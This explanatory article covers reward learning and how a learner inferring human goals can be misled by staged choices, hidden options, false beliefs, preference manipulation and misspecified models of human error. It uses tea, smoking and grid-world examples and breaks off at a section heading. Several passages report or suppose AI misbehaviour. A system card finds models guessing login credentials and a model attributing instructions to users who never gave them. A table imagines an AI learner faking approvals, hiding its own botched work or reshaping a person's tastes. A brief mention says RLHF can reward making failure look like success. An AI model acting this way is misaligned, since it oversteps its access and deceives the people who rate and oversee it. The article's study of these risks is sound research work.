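# How a Machine That Learns Human Goals from Behaviour Can Be Deceived

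## How machines infer what people want, and who can mislead them

Reward learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from evidence about what people want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, a programmer supplies a reward function, which is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. In reward learning, the system estimates that rule from what people do, choose or approve of. The system is called the learner, and the person whose behaviour it uses as evidence is called the demonstrator. Chatbot makers use reward learning to make their models helpful, and Google has used it to suggest driving routes.

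A deceiver is any party who shapes the evidence so that the learner infers a false reward function. How easily that works depends a good deal on what the learner assumes about people, because the same action can have different explanations. Someone can drink tea because they love it, because the coffee has run out or because they want to please their host.

### Why designers let a system learn its goal

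Designers have machines infer goals from behaviour because they often can't write the goal down correctly themselves. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot easily stop had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes him and gives a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the dirt out and clean it up repeatedly. For other tasks, it is hard to know how to start writing the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) mentions cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings.

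Mistakes of this kind still happen. Anthropic's system card for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes training tasks that opened on a login screen but supplied no password. Those tasks rewarded models for guessing one, and the habit spread. Anthropic then built a test from other computer tasks, and every model it tried guessed at credentials in every run.

### Three ways to learn a goal

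Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding the reward function that someone's behaviour optimises, given measurements of that behaviour over time. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set it out in 2000. Inferring a reward function has an advantage over copying the demonstrated behaviour, because a reward function can carry over to situations that no demonstration covered. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

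Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach a machine to do things that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function, a neural network, to the answers while the robot trained to score highly on it. About an hour of feedback was enough for the backflip. For a chatbot, people compare two answers to the same question instead of two clips.

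Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that human preferences are used to make a model helpful and harmless, while rewards from checkable outcomes, such as code that passes its tests, now dominate training for reasoning and for agents. Developers still use human comparisons, and Anthropic's system card mentions outside workers who help improve its models through "preference selection".

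An assistance game, also called cooperative IRL, puts a person and a machine in the same environment and scores both by the person's reward function, which only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed it partly because a robot that uses IRL to adopt the reward function of someone making morning coffee will try to get coffee for itself, when the person would like it to fetch them some. In an assistance game, the machine is scored on a reward function it doesn't know, so it gains by watching the person, asking questions and learning from corrections.

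For years nobody could solve such games outside toy problems with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the block-building game Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the design also removes the learner's incentive to deceive, because fooling the person doesn't increase the person's real reward. But the design doesn't protect against a third party who tampers with the evidence, and it relies on the learner having a fair idea of how people behave.

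### The human model inside each method

Whatever the evidence, the learner has to reason backwards from it, and the standard tool is Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last factor is the prior, the learner's belief about the reward function before it sees the choice. The factor before it is the probability that a person with that reward function would make that choice. The designer cannot get this probability from the choice itself, so they have to assume it or estimate it from other data. This factor is the human model, the learner's assumption about how a person's reward function turns into behaviour, including errors.

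The usual human model is Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the available options turns these weights into probabilities. A person who fits the formula chooses better options more often, with random error. The number β (beta) sets how reliable the person is. At zero every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a surprising range of behaviour fits this one formula, down to pushing a robot's arm aside or switching it off, provided the designer says which options the person was choosing among. For a demonstration the options are all the things the person could have done. For a comparison they are just the two items on the screen, and with β at 1 the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model,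 the standard one in RLHF:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward of item A. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues modified this formula by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes no matter how obvious the answer is.

Bradley–Terry assumes that a single reward function lies behind all the answers. This can fail because people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and because annotators disagree with one another, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a split vote may mean that two answers are about equally good, or that the comparison was hard and the raters were inattentive, but the formula treats both cases as a small gap in reward. Labellers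 may also reward confidence when the answer is wrong, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each of these is a misspecification, a mismatch between the model of human behaviour and how people behave.

Assistance games also depend on a model of human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that ordinary IRL is the robot's best strategy in such a game if the person acts as an expert who ignores the robot, and that condition is itself a human model. Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model to predict how a player will act. They tried eight, and the one that approximated Boltzmann rationality predicted real players worst.

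### Five cups of tea

Suppose a person likes either tea or coffee. The drink they like is worth 1 and the other 0, β is 1, and the learner starts at 50% for each possibility. A tea lover picks tea with probability e/(e + 1), where e is about 2.718, or about 73% of the time. A coffee lover picks tea about 27% of the time. After seeing one choice of tea, the learner raises the probability it gives to the person liking tea from 50% to 73%. Each further choice of tea multiplies the odds by e, so after five choices in total the odds are about 148 to 1, a probability of 99.3%.

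Anyone who can stage five choices can therefore decide what the learner concludes, without access to its code or special knowledge of how it works.

A deceiver has to add more false choices when the learner also sees genuine ones. In this model, only the margin of teas over coffees affects what the learner infers. A real coffee lover chooses about 73 coffees and 27 teas in every hundred choices, so a deceiver facing that record has to add about 51 teas to make the learner 99.3% confident that the person prefers tea. Of these, 46 cancel the coffee margin and five bring the confidence to that level. The deceiver needs fewer teas if the learner assumes the person chooses more reliably. With β at 2, three unopposed teas shift the learner's estimate further than five do with β at 1.

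Allowing for random answers barely helps. If the learner assumes that 10% of choices are pure chance, one choice of tea raises its estimate to 71% and five raise it to 98.8%. Unlike random errors, staged choices all favour the same drink. The learner treats five staged choices as five independent pieces of evidence, and its estimate would move less only if it assigned some probability to one person having staged all five.

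### Who can deceive, and where they get in

Staging the record is one of several methods of deception. The deceiver may be the demonstrator, an outsider, another AI system or the learner itself. Each can manipulate the record of choices, the options on offer, or the demonstrator's beliefs or wants. The table uses the example of a household assistant that is learning which drink to serve.

| Deceiver | The record | The options offered | The demonstrator's beliefs | The demonstrator's wants |
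|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Picks tea while the assistant watches, though coffee is the favourite | Hides the coffee first, so that tea is the only drink to pick | Pretends to think the coffee has run out, so that a liking for tea goes unnoticed | No way in: a person who really comes to like tea is showing a true want |
| Outsider | Adds five teas to the log | Takes the coffee out of the kitchen | Tells the person that the coffee has gone off | Advertises tea until the person's taste changes |
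| Another AI | Rates drinks in the person's place and favours tea | Draws up menus that leave out coffee | Gives the person a false account of what is in each cup | Praises tea in daily conversation until the person prefers it |
| Learner | Logs an approval that nobody gave | Asks only about tea against drinks the person dislikes | Conceals that it botched the last order, and gets a good rating | Serves tea so often that the person acquires the taste |

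Researchers use the term preference poisoning for corrupting the comparisons or ratings used to learn a reward function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists both AI feedback and human annotators as sources of preference labels, so other AI systems could also corrupt them. The learner itself can falsify the record if it has access to it. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model attributed instructions to a user who had never given them.

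Someone can mislead a learner without falsifying any record of what a person chose, by changing the options the person had. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner often does not observe what else the person could have chosen, and may get it wrong. If somebody has removed the coffee, a choice of tea carries no information about taste, but a learner that assumes coffee was available still becomes 73% confident that the person prefers tea.

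False beliefs can mislead the learner in much the same way. Rawat and Rust describe a common assumption in this research, called rational expectations, that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the real odds. Suppose a coffee lover has heard that a particular jar of coffee will taste foul, and so values the coffee at −1 and the tea at 0. By the Boltzmann formula, that person picks tea 73% of the time, as often as a real tea lover. A learner that assumes rational expectations will wrongly infer a preference for tea, even though the choices are sincere and the log is correct.

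Deception is hard to define when someone has changed what a person wants. The record of the person's behaviour is accurate, their options were real, they believed nothing false, and the learner correctly infers what they now want. Calling that result false requires a standard other than the person's present wants, such as what they wanted before anyone tried to change them, and researchers do not agree on the standard.

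### Honest error and open teaching

A machine can learn the wrong goal even when nobody deceives it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive into it. The paper proposes that the robot treat the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. This requires a model of human designers, which assumes that they tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the settings they had in mind. The robot can then infer that Alice's function is no guide to lava, and steer around it.

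Alice gains nothing from the robot's mistake, and she would help to correct it. In deception, the false result benefits the party that produced it, even if that party had no plan to deceive. If training rewards good ratings, it can favour behaviour that makes a failure look like a success, which Laidlaw and colleagues give as a drawback of RLHF. The difference matters to anyone trying to fix the learner, because a deceiver, unlike an honest error, may adapt while the designer studies the problem.

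Open teaching is harder to tell apart from deception. In a toy problem from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Making two staples is the best immediate choice, worth 1.02 against 1.00 for one of each. But a robot that starts with no assumption about which item the person prefers, and takes the two staples as simply the person's best immediate choice, infers a strong preference for staples. It then makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by giving up 0.02 and acting against an immediate preference, and the robot gets a more accurate estimate of what the person values.

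A robot that assumes people aren't trying to teach it can be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a block-building task with two possible target shapes. At a certain point, the only efficient move towards one shape is to place a block at the side, while a block at the side or on top would be efficient for the other. A side placement can therefore at most double the robot's odds for the first shape. If the robot started at 20% for that shape, it reaches only 33%, and the person can do nothing to stop it from building the wrong one. A robot that treats each move as a deliberate signal doesn't have this limit. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that because it is more responsive, the person has more control even when its model of them is inaccurate. That seems right for a person who wants the robot to learn the truth, but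 such a robot also gives more weight to faked signals.

A person has little reason to fake their preferences to a robot that works only for them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this changes when the robot serves several people with different tastes, because each may get a better outcome by misrepresenting their own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling comparisons from many raters can create the same incentive. Like the paperclip maker, a person who exaggerates a taste to outweigh the others passes over the best immediate choice to influence what the robot infers. A robot that sees only the choice cannot distinguish this person from the paperclip maker.

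## Choosing a model of human error

The goals a learner infers from a person's choices depend on the mistakes its designer expects people to make. The designer can treat mistakes as random, model specific biases that psychologists have described, train the learner to infer biases from data, or keep every reward function consistent with the behaviour instead of choosing one.

### Random error

Boltzmann rationality is a reasonable default because it fits many kinds of behaviour, has only one parameter to set (β), and does limited harm when β is wrong. In a single choice, β and the reward always appear multiplied together, so a designer who assumes that β is 2 when it is really 1 will, given enough data, learn rewards half as large as the true ones but in the right order. The learner may be overconfident after a few choices, but a long record of honest choices won't lead it to conclude that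 a coffee lover prefers tea.

People repeat their mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long record, but this person's errors all point the same way. More data therefore makes a learner that assumes random errors more certain that the person wants to smoke. The learner can correctly predict that the person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

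### Writing in particular biases

To write a bias into a learner, the designer needs a formula for it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, get theirs by altering the Bellman equation, which describes a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over actions of Σ P(s′) × [r + γ × V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of being in situation s, P(s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and r is the immediate reward. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. Each change to the equation models a person with a particular weakness.

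| Bias | How the person plans | Change to the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Usually takes the better action, sometimes a worse one | A weighted average replaces the maximum |
| Short-sightedness | Gives later rewards too little weight, or ignores everything beyond a few steps | γ is lower, or the calculation stops early |
| Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as nearly certain | P is more extreme than the real odds |
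| Optimism | Overrates the chance of good outcomes | P leans towards valuable outcomes |
| Loss aversion | Minds a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain | Negative values of r weigh more |
| Duration neglect | Cares about the best moment, not the total | A maximum replaces the sum of present and future reward |

A person can also plan sensibly based on a false belief, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open.

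Hyperbolic discounting is a kind of impatience that makes people abandon their own plans. Under this model, the present value of a delayed reward is:

value = reward / (1 + k × delay)

The number k sets how impatient the person is. With k at 1 and the delay in days, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 now, and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44. So the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when day 30 comes. A constant discount factor never produces this reversal, because each extra day of delay shrinks a reward's value by the same proportion.

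It also matters whether the person expects the reversal. Evans and colleagues use the example of someone whose way to a vegetarian cafe leads past a doughnut shop. Suppose the doughnut is worth 6 and is 5 steps away, the cafe is worth 10 and is 7 steps away, and k is 1, with delay measured in steps. At the start, the cafe has the higher discounted value, 1.25 against 1.00. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the cafe 3.33. A naive planner, who doesn't expect to change their mind, sets off for the cafe and ends up with a doughnut. A sophisticated planner knows what will happen at the door, so they take an 8-step route that avoids the shop, and by that route the cafe is still worth 1.11 at the start.

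### Inferring the bias and the preference together

The designer doesn't have to know in advance which bias a person has. Evans and colleagues give their learner a large set of possible people, who differ in their rewards, beliefs, impatience and level of random error. Some discount hyperbolically, and these may be naive or sophisticated. The learner applies Bayes' rule to these possible people, instead of to reward functions alone, and gives more weight to those more likely to have behaved as observed.

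Suppose somebody heads for the cafe but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, even though an identical shop was closer to where they started. That route is poor whichever food they prefer, so the learner infers that the person either makes many random errors or is naive. If they are naive, they must value the cafe more than the doughnut, or they would not have set out for it. But they can't value it very much more, or they would have walked past the doughnut shop.

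In another case, the learner saw a person choose lunch three times. The person ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the long way round. The learner inferred a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the cafe, despite the single visit, because avoiding temptation explains the detour well. A learner that doesn't model hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and has to attribute the detour to random error.

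Evans and colleagues showed the same lunches to 50 people, and 54% of them thought that the diner preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the answers are compatible with an even split. The lunches were drawings on a map, so there was no real diner whose preference could show which answer was right. In the other experiments, people's explanations depended on what they knew about the walker. Those who knew that the walker was well informed and had been to the cafe before rated temptation highest as an explanation. Those without this background more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference.

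Joint inference changes what a deceiver has to fake. In the tea example, the Boltzmann learner's conclusion depends only on how many more teas than coffees the deceiver chooses. With the learner of Evans and colleagues, one staged detour could outweigh two ordinary lunches as evidence.

### Why a biased person can reveal more

If the learner's model of human error is right, a biased person can reveal more to it than a perfectly rational one, because the biased person's behaviour may vary more with what they want. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two cars whether or not they care much about speed, so the manoeuvre reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver goes off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and otherwise merges normally.

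The learner had four possible reward functions, so a blind guess would give each a probability of 25%. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, it typically still gave the true one about 25%, compared with about 50% after watching a driver who planned three steps ahead.

Random error can also make choices more informative. A perfectly rational person picks tea every time, whether they slightly prefer it or can't stand coffee. Under Boltzmann rationality with β at 1, a person picks tea 73% of the time if they value it 1 more than coffee, and 50.5% of the time if they value it 0.02 more. A long record of choices therefore shows both which drink they prefer and how strongly.

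Chan and colleagues also tested the biases in 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions. Every bias except loss aversion, at some strength, let the learner infer the reward better than rational behaviour did. All these results are for a learner that has the right model of the human. When the learner instead used the standard Boltzmann model for a person with a systematic bias, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

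In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the person considered both, so it infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that confused the two forms of short-sightedness in the table. This is the best argument for building named biases into the model, but the evidence comes from simulated people with one bias each. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody can check a learner's answer against a real person's reward function. Real people have several biases at once, including some that psychologists haven't yet described.

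### When a small error matters

No human model will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know how quickly the inferred reward function gets worse as the model's error grows. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Their theorem covers any task in which actions vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, and any record of demonstrations. However small an error the designer allows in the human model, there is a possible demonstrator within that limit whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but whose reward function is far from the one the learner infers. The squared distance between these two reward functions is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two candidates.

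In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and their reward function favours one end or the other. The learner sees a single choice, 1, and infers that the person prefers the high end. The person actually prefers the low end but wildly overvalues a tiny range of numbers very close to 1. This range is so small that the person almost always behaves as the learner's model predicts, but the one observed choice falls inside it.

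Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, since the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions. For better-behaved cases they prove a limit on the damage:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between person and model

The divergence measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions. The number c is larger when the action probabilities determine the reward function more precisely. If the designer halves the divergence, the limit on the squared error also halves.

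The proof assumes that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further won't make that action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation task can violate this assumption, because moving up may be the best action when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

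The guarantee can also be too loose to use. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in γ / ((1 − assumed γ) × (1 − true γ))

With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.90, the upper limit on the divergence is 400. That is too loose to be useful, because a model that treats all five actions as equally likely never has a divergence above 1.6.

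The experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate these players, then gradually changed the learner's human model from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the model improved, with no sign that small flaws in the model caused large errors. The test was easy, though, because the learner had to infer only the position of the landing pad.

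The guarantee also holds only on average over records drawn from the person's own behaviour. A deceiver who selects which actions are recorded breaks this condition, and can deliberately supply the kind of unrepresentative record that Hong and colleagues consider unlikely to arise by chance.

### Learning the biases from data

Designers who don't trust any list of biases can try to learn the human model itself. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the appeal with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that wrongly attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that they can do it again.

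Data alone is not enough to choose a model of human error, because any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and biases. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also gave the learner either some tasks with the person's reward function provided, or a starting assumption that the person plans almost perfectly. The learner used a neural network as its human model.

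An experiment tested the idea on 8,000 demonstrations in randomly generated mazes. The twelve simulated demonstrators were a perfect planner and five biased ones, each with and without added random error. The table gives the reward a planner earned by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Human model | Average of all twelve | Perfect planner | Perfect planner plus random error |
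|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact calculation of perfect planning | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network trained on the person's behaviour in tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network and rewards fitted together with no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The near-exact calculation was the best model for a perfect planner but close to useless once that planner made random errors. The network trained in tasks with known rewards was more reliable, and its worst result for any demonstrator was 79.2%. But it scored about 11 points lower than the near-exact calculation when the demonstrator was a perfect planner, because the network only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended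 a middle ground between learning from data and using known biases. The bottom row shows how much the method depends on the added assumptions.

A deceiver can also exploit tasks with known rewards. If someone misreports what a person wanted in those tasks, the learner will form a false model of the person's biases and use it to interpret everything else the person does.

### Options the person never had

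A learner may misread a person who made no mistake because it is wrong about their situation. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A learner that assumes the shopper compared the two bags will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more. It is wrong about the choice set, which is the set of options the person was choosing among.

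Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four grid worlds containing lava. They gave the person one choice set and the learner a different one. They then measured regret, the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every type of mismatch, but the average regret differed widely between types.

When the person's best option was both among the options they had and among those the learner assumed they had, a learner that imagined extra options did better than a correctly informed one by 0.04 on average, and a learner that overlooked some options did worse by the same amount. The effects are equal and opposite because swapping the two sets of options turns one kind of error into the other.

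Regret was much higher, with a mean of 2.06 and a worst case of 24.7, when the best option existed only in the learner's set and the person also had options that the learner didn't know about. Suppose a person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. If every other route in the learner's set is shorter and has less lava, the person seems to have picked the worst one. The learner then infers that the person prefers longer routes and more lava, when they actually prefer less of both.

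A natural human habit, considering only routes that end at the goal, can also cause a mismatch. In a further test, the simulated person had this habit, but the learner assumed that they had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. This one extra route led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a large choice set, since that makes the harmless mismatches more likely. This seems sensible against accidents but doesn't help if someone hides options on purpose. When an outsider takes the coffee out of a coffee lover's kitchen, the learner's choice set is larger than the person's, which is missing the best option. In the random trials, this kind of mismatch produced a mean regret of 0.23. A deceiver can do more harm than a random trial by choosing which option to hide.

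### Information missing from the record

The learner may also lack information that the person had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records don't include blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

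One method estimates how much information might be missing from patient records. It first fits one reward function to all the records and holds it fixed. Then, for each patient, it searches for the smallest adjustments to the reward that make the doctors' decisions look close to optimal. Larger adjustments suggest that the records leave out more of what the doctors knew.

In a cancer simulator, the average adjustment rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition. With real intensive-care records, the average was 13.7 when the learner had only the time and 5.6 when it also had 14 clinical measurements. Even with all 14 measurements, the adjustments raised the share of treatment decisions the learner could match from 63% to 89%.

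This improvement doesn't prove that information was missing, because a learner that can adjust the reward for each patient will fit the record better even if nothing was missing. The method also assumes that the doctors are nearly always right, so it treats real mistakes as signs of missing information. Someone could mislead the learner by deleting a column from the records. Every recorded treatment would still be accurate, but good decisions would look like errors.

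### People who are still finding out what they like

All these models treat the person as fixed, but people often discover their preferences as they go. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a machine can infer by watching such a person. Their example is a film viewer who tries several genres before deciding that they enjoy thrillers most.

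How much the learner can infer depends on how the person improves. Suppose the designer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from picking the wrong films shrinks towards zero. The learner can then find the viewer's favourite option simply by predicting whatever they chose last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the whole reward function, because someone who has settled on thrillers no longer provides evidence about whether they would rather watch a western or a musical.

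The learner can do better if the viewer keeps making Boltzmann errors while their estimates of what they like become accurate. It can then estimate the value of every option from how often the viewer picks it, so continued random error again makes the viewer's choices more informative.

### Keeping a set of possible rewards

A designer can also keep every reward function consistent with the behaviour instead of choosing a detailed model of error. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* for groups in which nobody is an expert. The designer states a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The learner rejects any reward function under which a demonstrator falls short by more than their limit, and keeps the rest. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

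A group of demonstrators can reveal the right goal even if each member is far from optimal. Kim and colleagues built a grid world with 20 shortcuts and gave each demonstrator knowledge of only one. They scored behaviour using the learned reward, and measured error as the gap between the score of the truly best behaviour and the maximum possible score. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, their method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error of a standard method that treats mistakes as random barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, and at any given shortcut nearly all of these demonstrators did the wrong thing.

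A similar difference appeared with a small language model that learned to judge answers to arithmetic problems. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five tools. The set-based method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average. The standard method did so 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The learner still has to act on some reward function, and the set always includes useless ones. A function that scores everything equally passes every test, because nobody can fall short under it. Kim and colleagues avoid such functions by picking the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy the designer knows to be poor. But the equal-scoring function keeps the set from ever being empty, even when the demonstrators badly contradict one another, so the designer can't use an empty set as a warning.

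The method also relies on the stated limits being right. If a demonstrator is worse than the designer thinks, the learner may reject the true reward function, and adding honest demonstrators cannot restore it. A single deceiver whom the designer trusts to be almost perfect could therefore cause the learner to reject the true reward function.

Another way to narrow down the possibilities is to choose the conditions under which people demonstrate. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner pick the conditions that should be most informative. For example, a robotics laboratory could change the weight or friction of the objects an operator handles. Their learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to reach equally good results. However, it assumes a particular level of random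 error in the expert's behaviour, and if that assumption is wrong, it adds an error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal.

### Signs of a bad model

The clearest sign of a bad human model is a person making a choice that the model rules out. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe behaviour when a person picks something outside the learner's choice set. This check can reveal that the set is missing an option, but not that it includes one the person never had.

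Errors that cluster in particular situations are another warning, because purely random mistakes should occur wherever the options are close in value. In one of Benac and colleagues' navigation tasks, ordinary IRL predicted nearly every move correctly except around a single fork, where its accuracy was 68%. The demonstrators had information about which way to go that the learner lacked.

Accurate predictions are weak evidence that the learner has the right reward function. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each learner predicted a demonstrator's moves in mazes with new walls. When the demonstrator was a perfect planner, the network fitted with no starting assumption predicted best, at 72%, but its reward function earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The near-exact calculation predicted just 26% of the moves, but its reward function earned 98.1%. A designer who chose the human model by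 its predictions alone would therefore have picked the network. Prediction can be a poor guide because several moves in a maze are often equally good, so a learner can have the right reward function and still fail to predict which move the demonstrator will make.

A careful deceiver can avoid all of these warnings. When β is 1, a real tea lover picks tea five times in a row about 21% of the time, so five staged choices of tea would look ordinary.

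## Why behaviour cannot show which choices are mistakes

Suppose a learner had unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do in every possible situation. Paul Christiano calls using this table to work out roughly what the person wants the "easy goal inference problem", and he considers it far from solved. It is easy only compared with the real task, in which the learner sees a small sample of behaviour that somebody may have staged.

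With the table, the learner can predict the person perfectly. But a machine that copies someone perfectly also copies their mistakes. To do better than the person, it has to distinguish their mistakes from their good choices, so Christiano calls the model of error "the main affair". A crude model is good enough for driving from one place to another, because people do that more or less rationally. He doubts it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

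### Any goal fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that the table is not enough to determine what the person wants. They explain behaviour by pairing a reward function with a human model. The pair fits if a person with that reward function, acting as the human model describes, would do exactly what the table shows. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a human model that makes the pair fit. To prove this, they choose the human model under which people behave as observed whatever their reward function is.

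Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inferring a reward function from behaviour. Some reward functions differ only by a constant, which changes no choice. Others look alike only because the learner has observed too few situations, and it can tell them apart by observing the person in more. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even when the learner knows what the person does in every situation.

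It also appears in Bayes' rule. To work out how likely some behaviour is under a reward function, the learner has to add up over all the human models it considers possible:

P(behaviour | reward function) = Σ P(behaviour | reward function, human model) × P(human model)

The last factor must come from something other than the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

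Suppose a person never smokes in the morning and always smokes in the evening. A friend might say that this person wants to quit but gives in to a craving at the end of the day, though four other explanations fit the behaviour equally well.

| Explanation | Human model | Reward function | What a machine would do to maximise the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's | Takes the better option in the morning, always smokes in the evening | Not smoking 1, smoking 0 | Help the person through the evening without a cigarette |
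| Indifferent | Smokes only in the evening, whatever the rewards | Always 0 | Anything, as every outcome scores the same |
| Greedy | Always takes the option with the higher immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Keep the habit exactly as it is |
| Anti-greedy | Always takes the option with the lower immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Make the person smoke in the morning and stop them in the evening |
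| The friend's, reversed | Takes the worse option in the morning, always smokes in the evening | Not smoking −1, smoking 0 | Get the person to smoke all day |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Anyone can build them from a record of behaviour without knowing anything else about the person. The reversed pair comes from taking the friend's explanation and changing the sign of both the rewards and the person's response to them.

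### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

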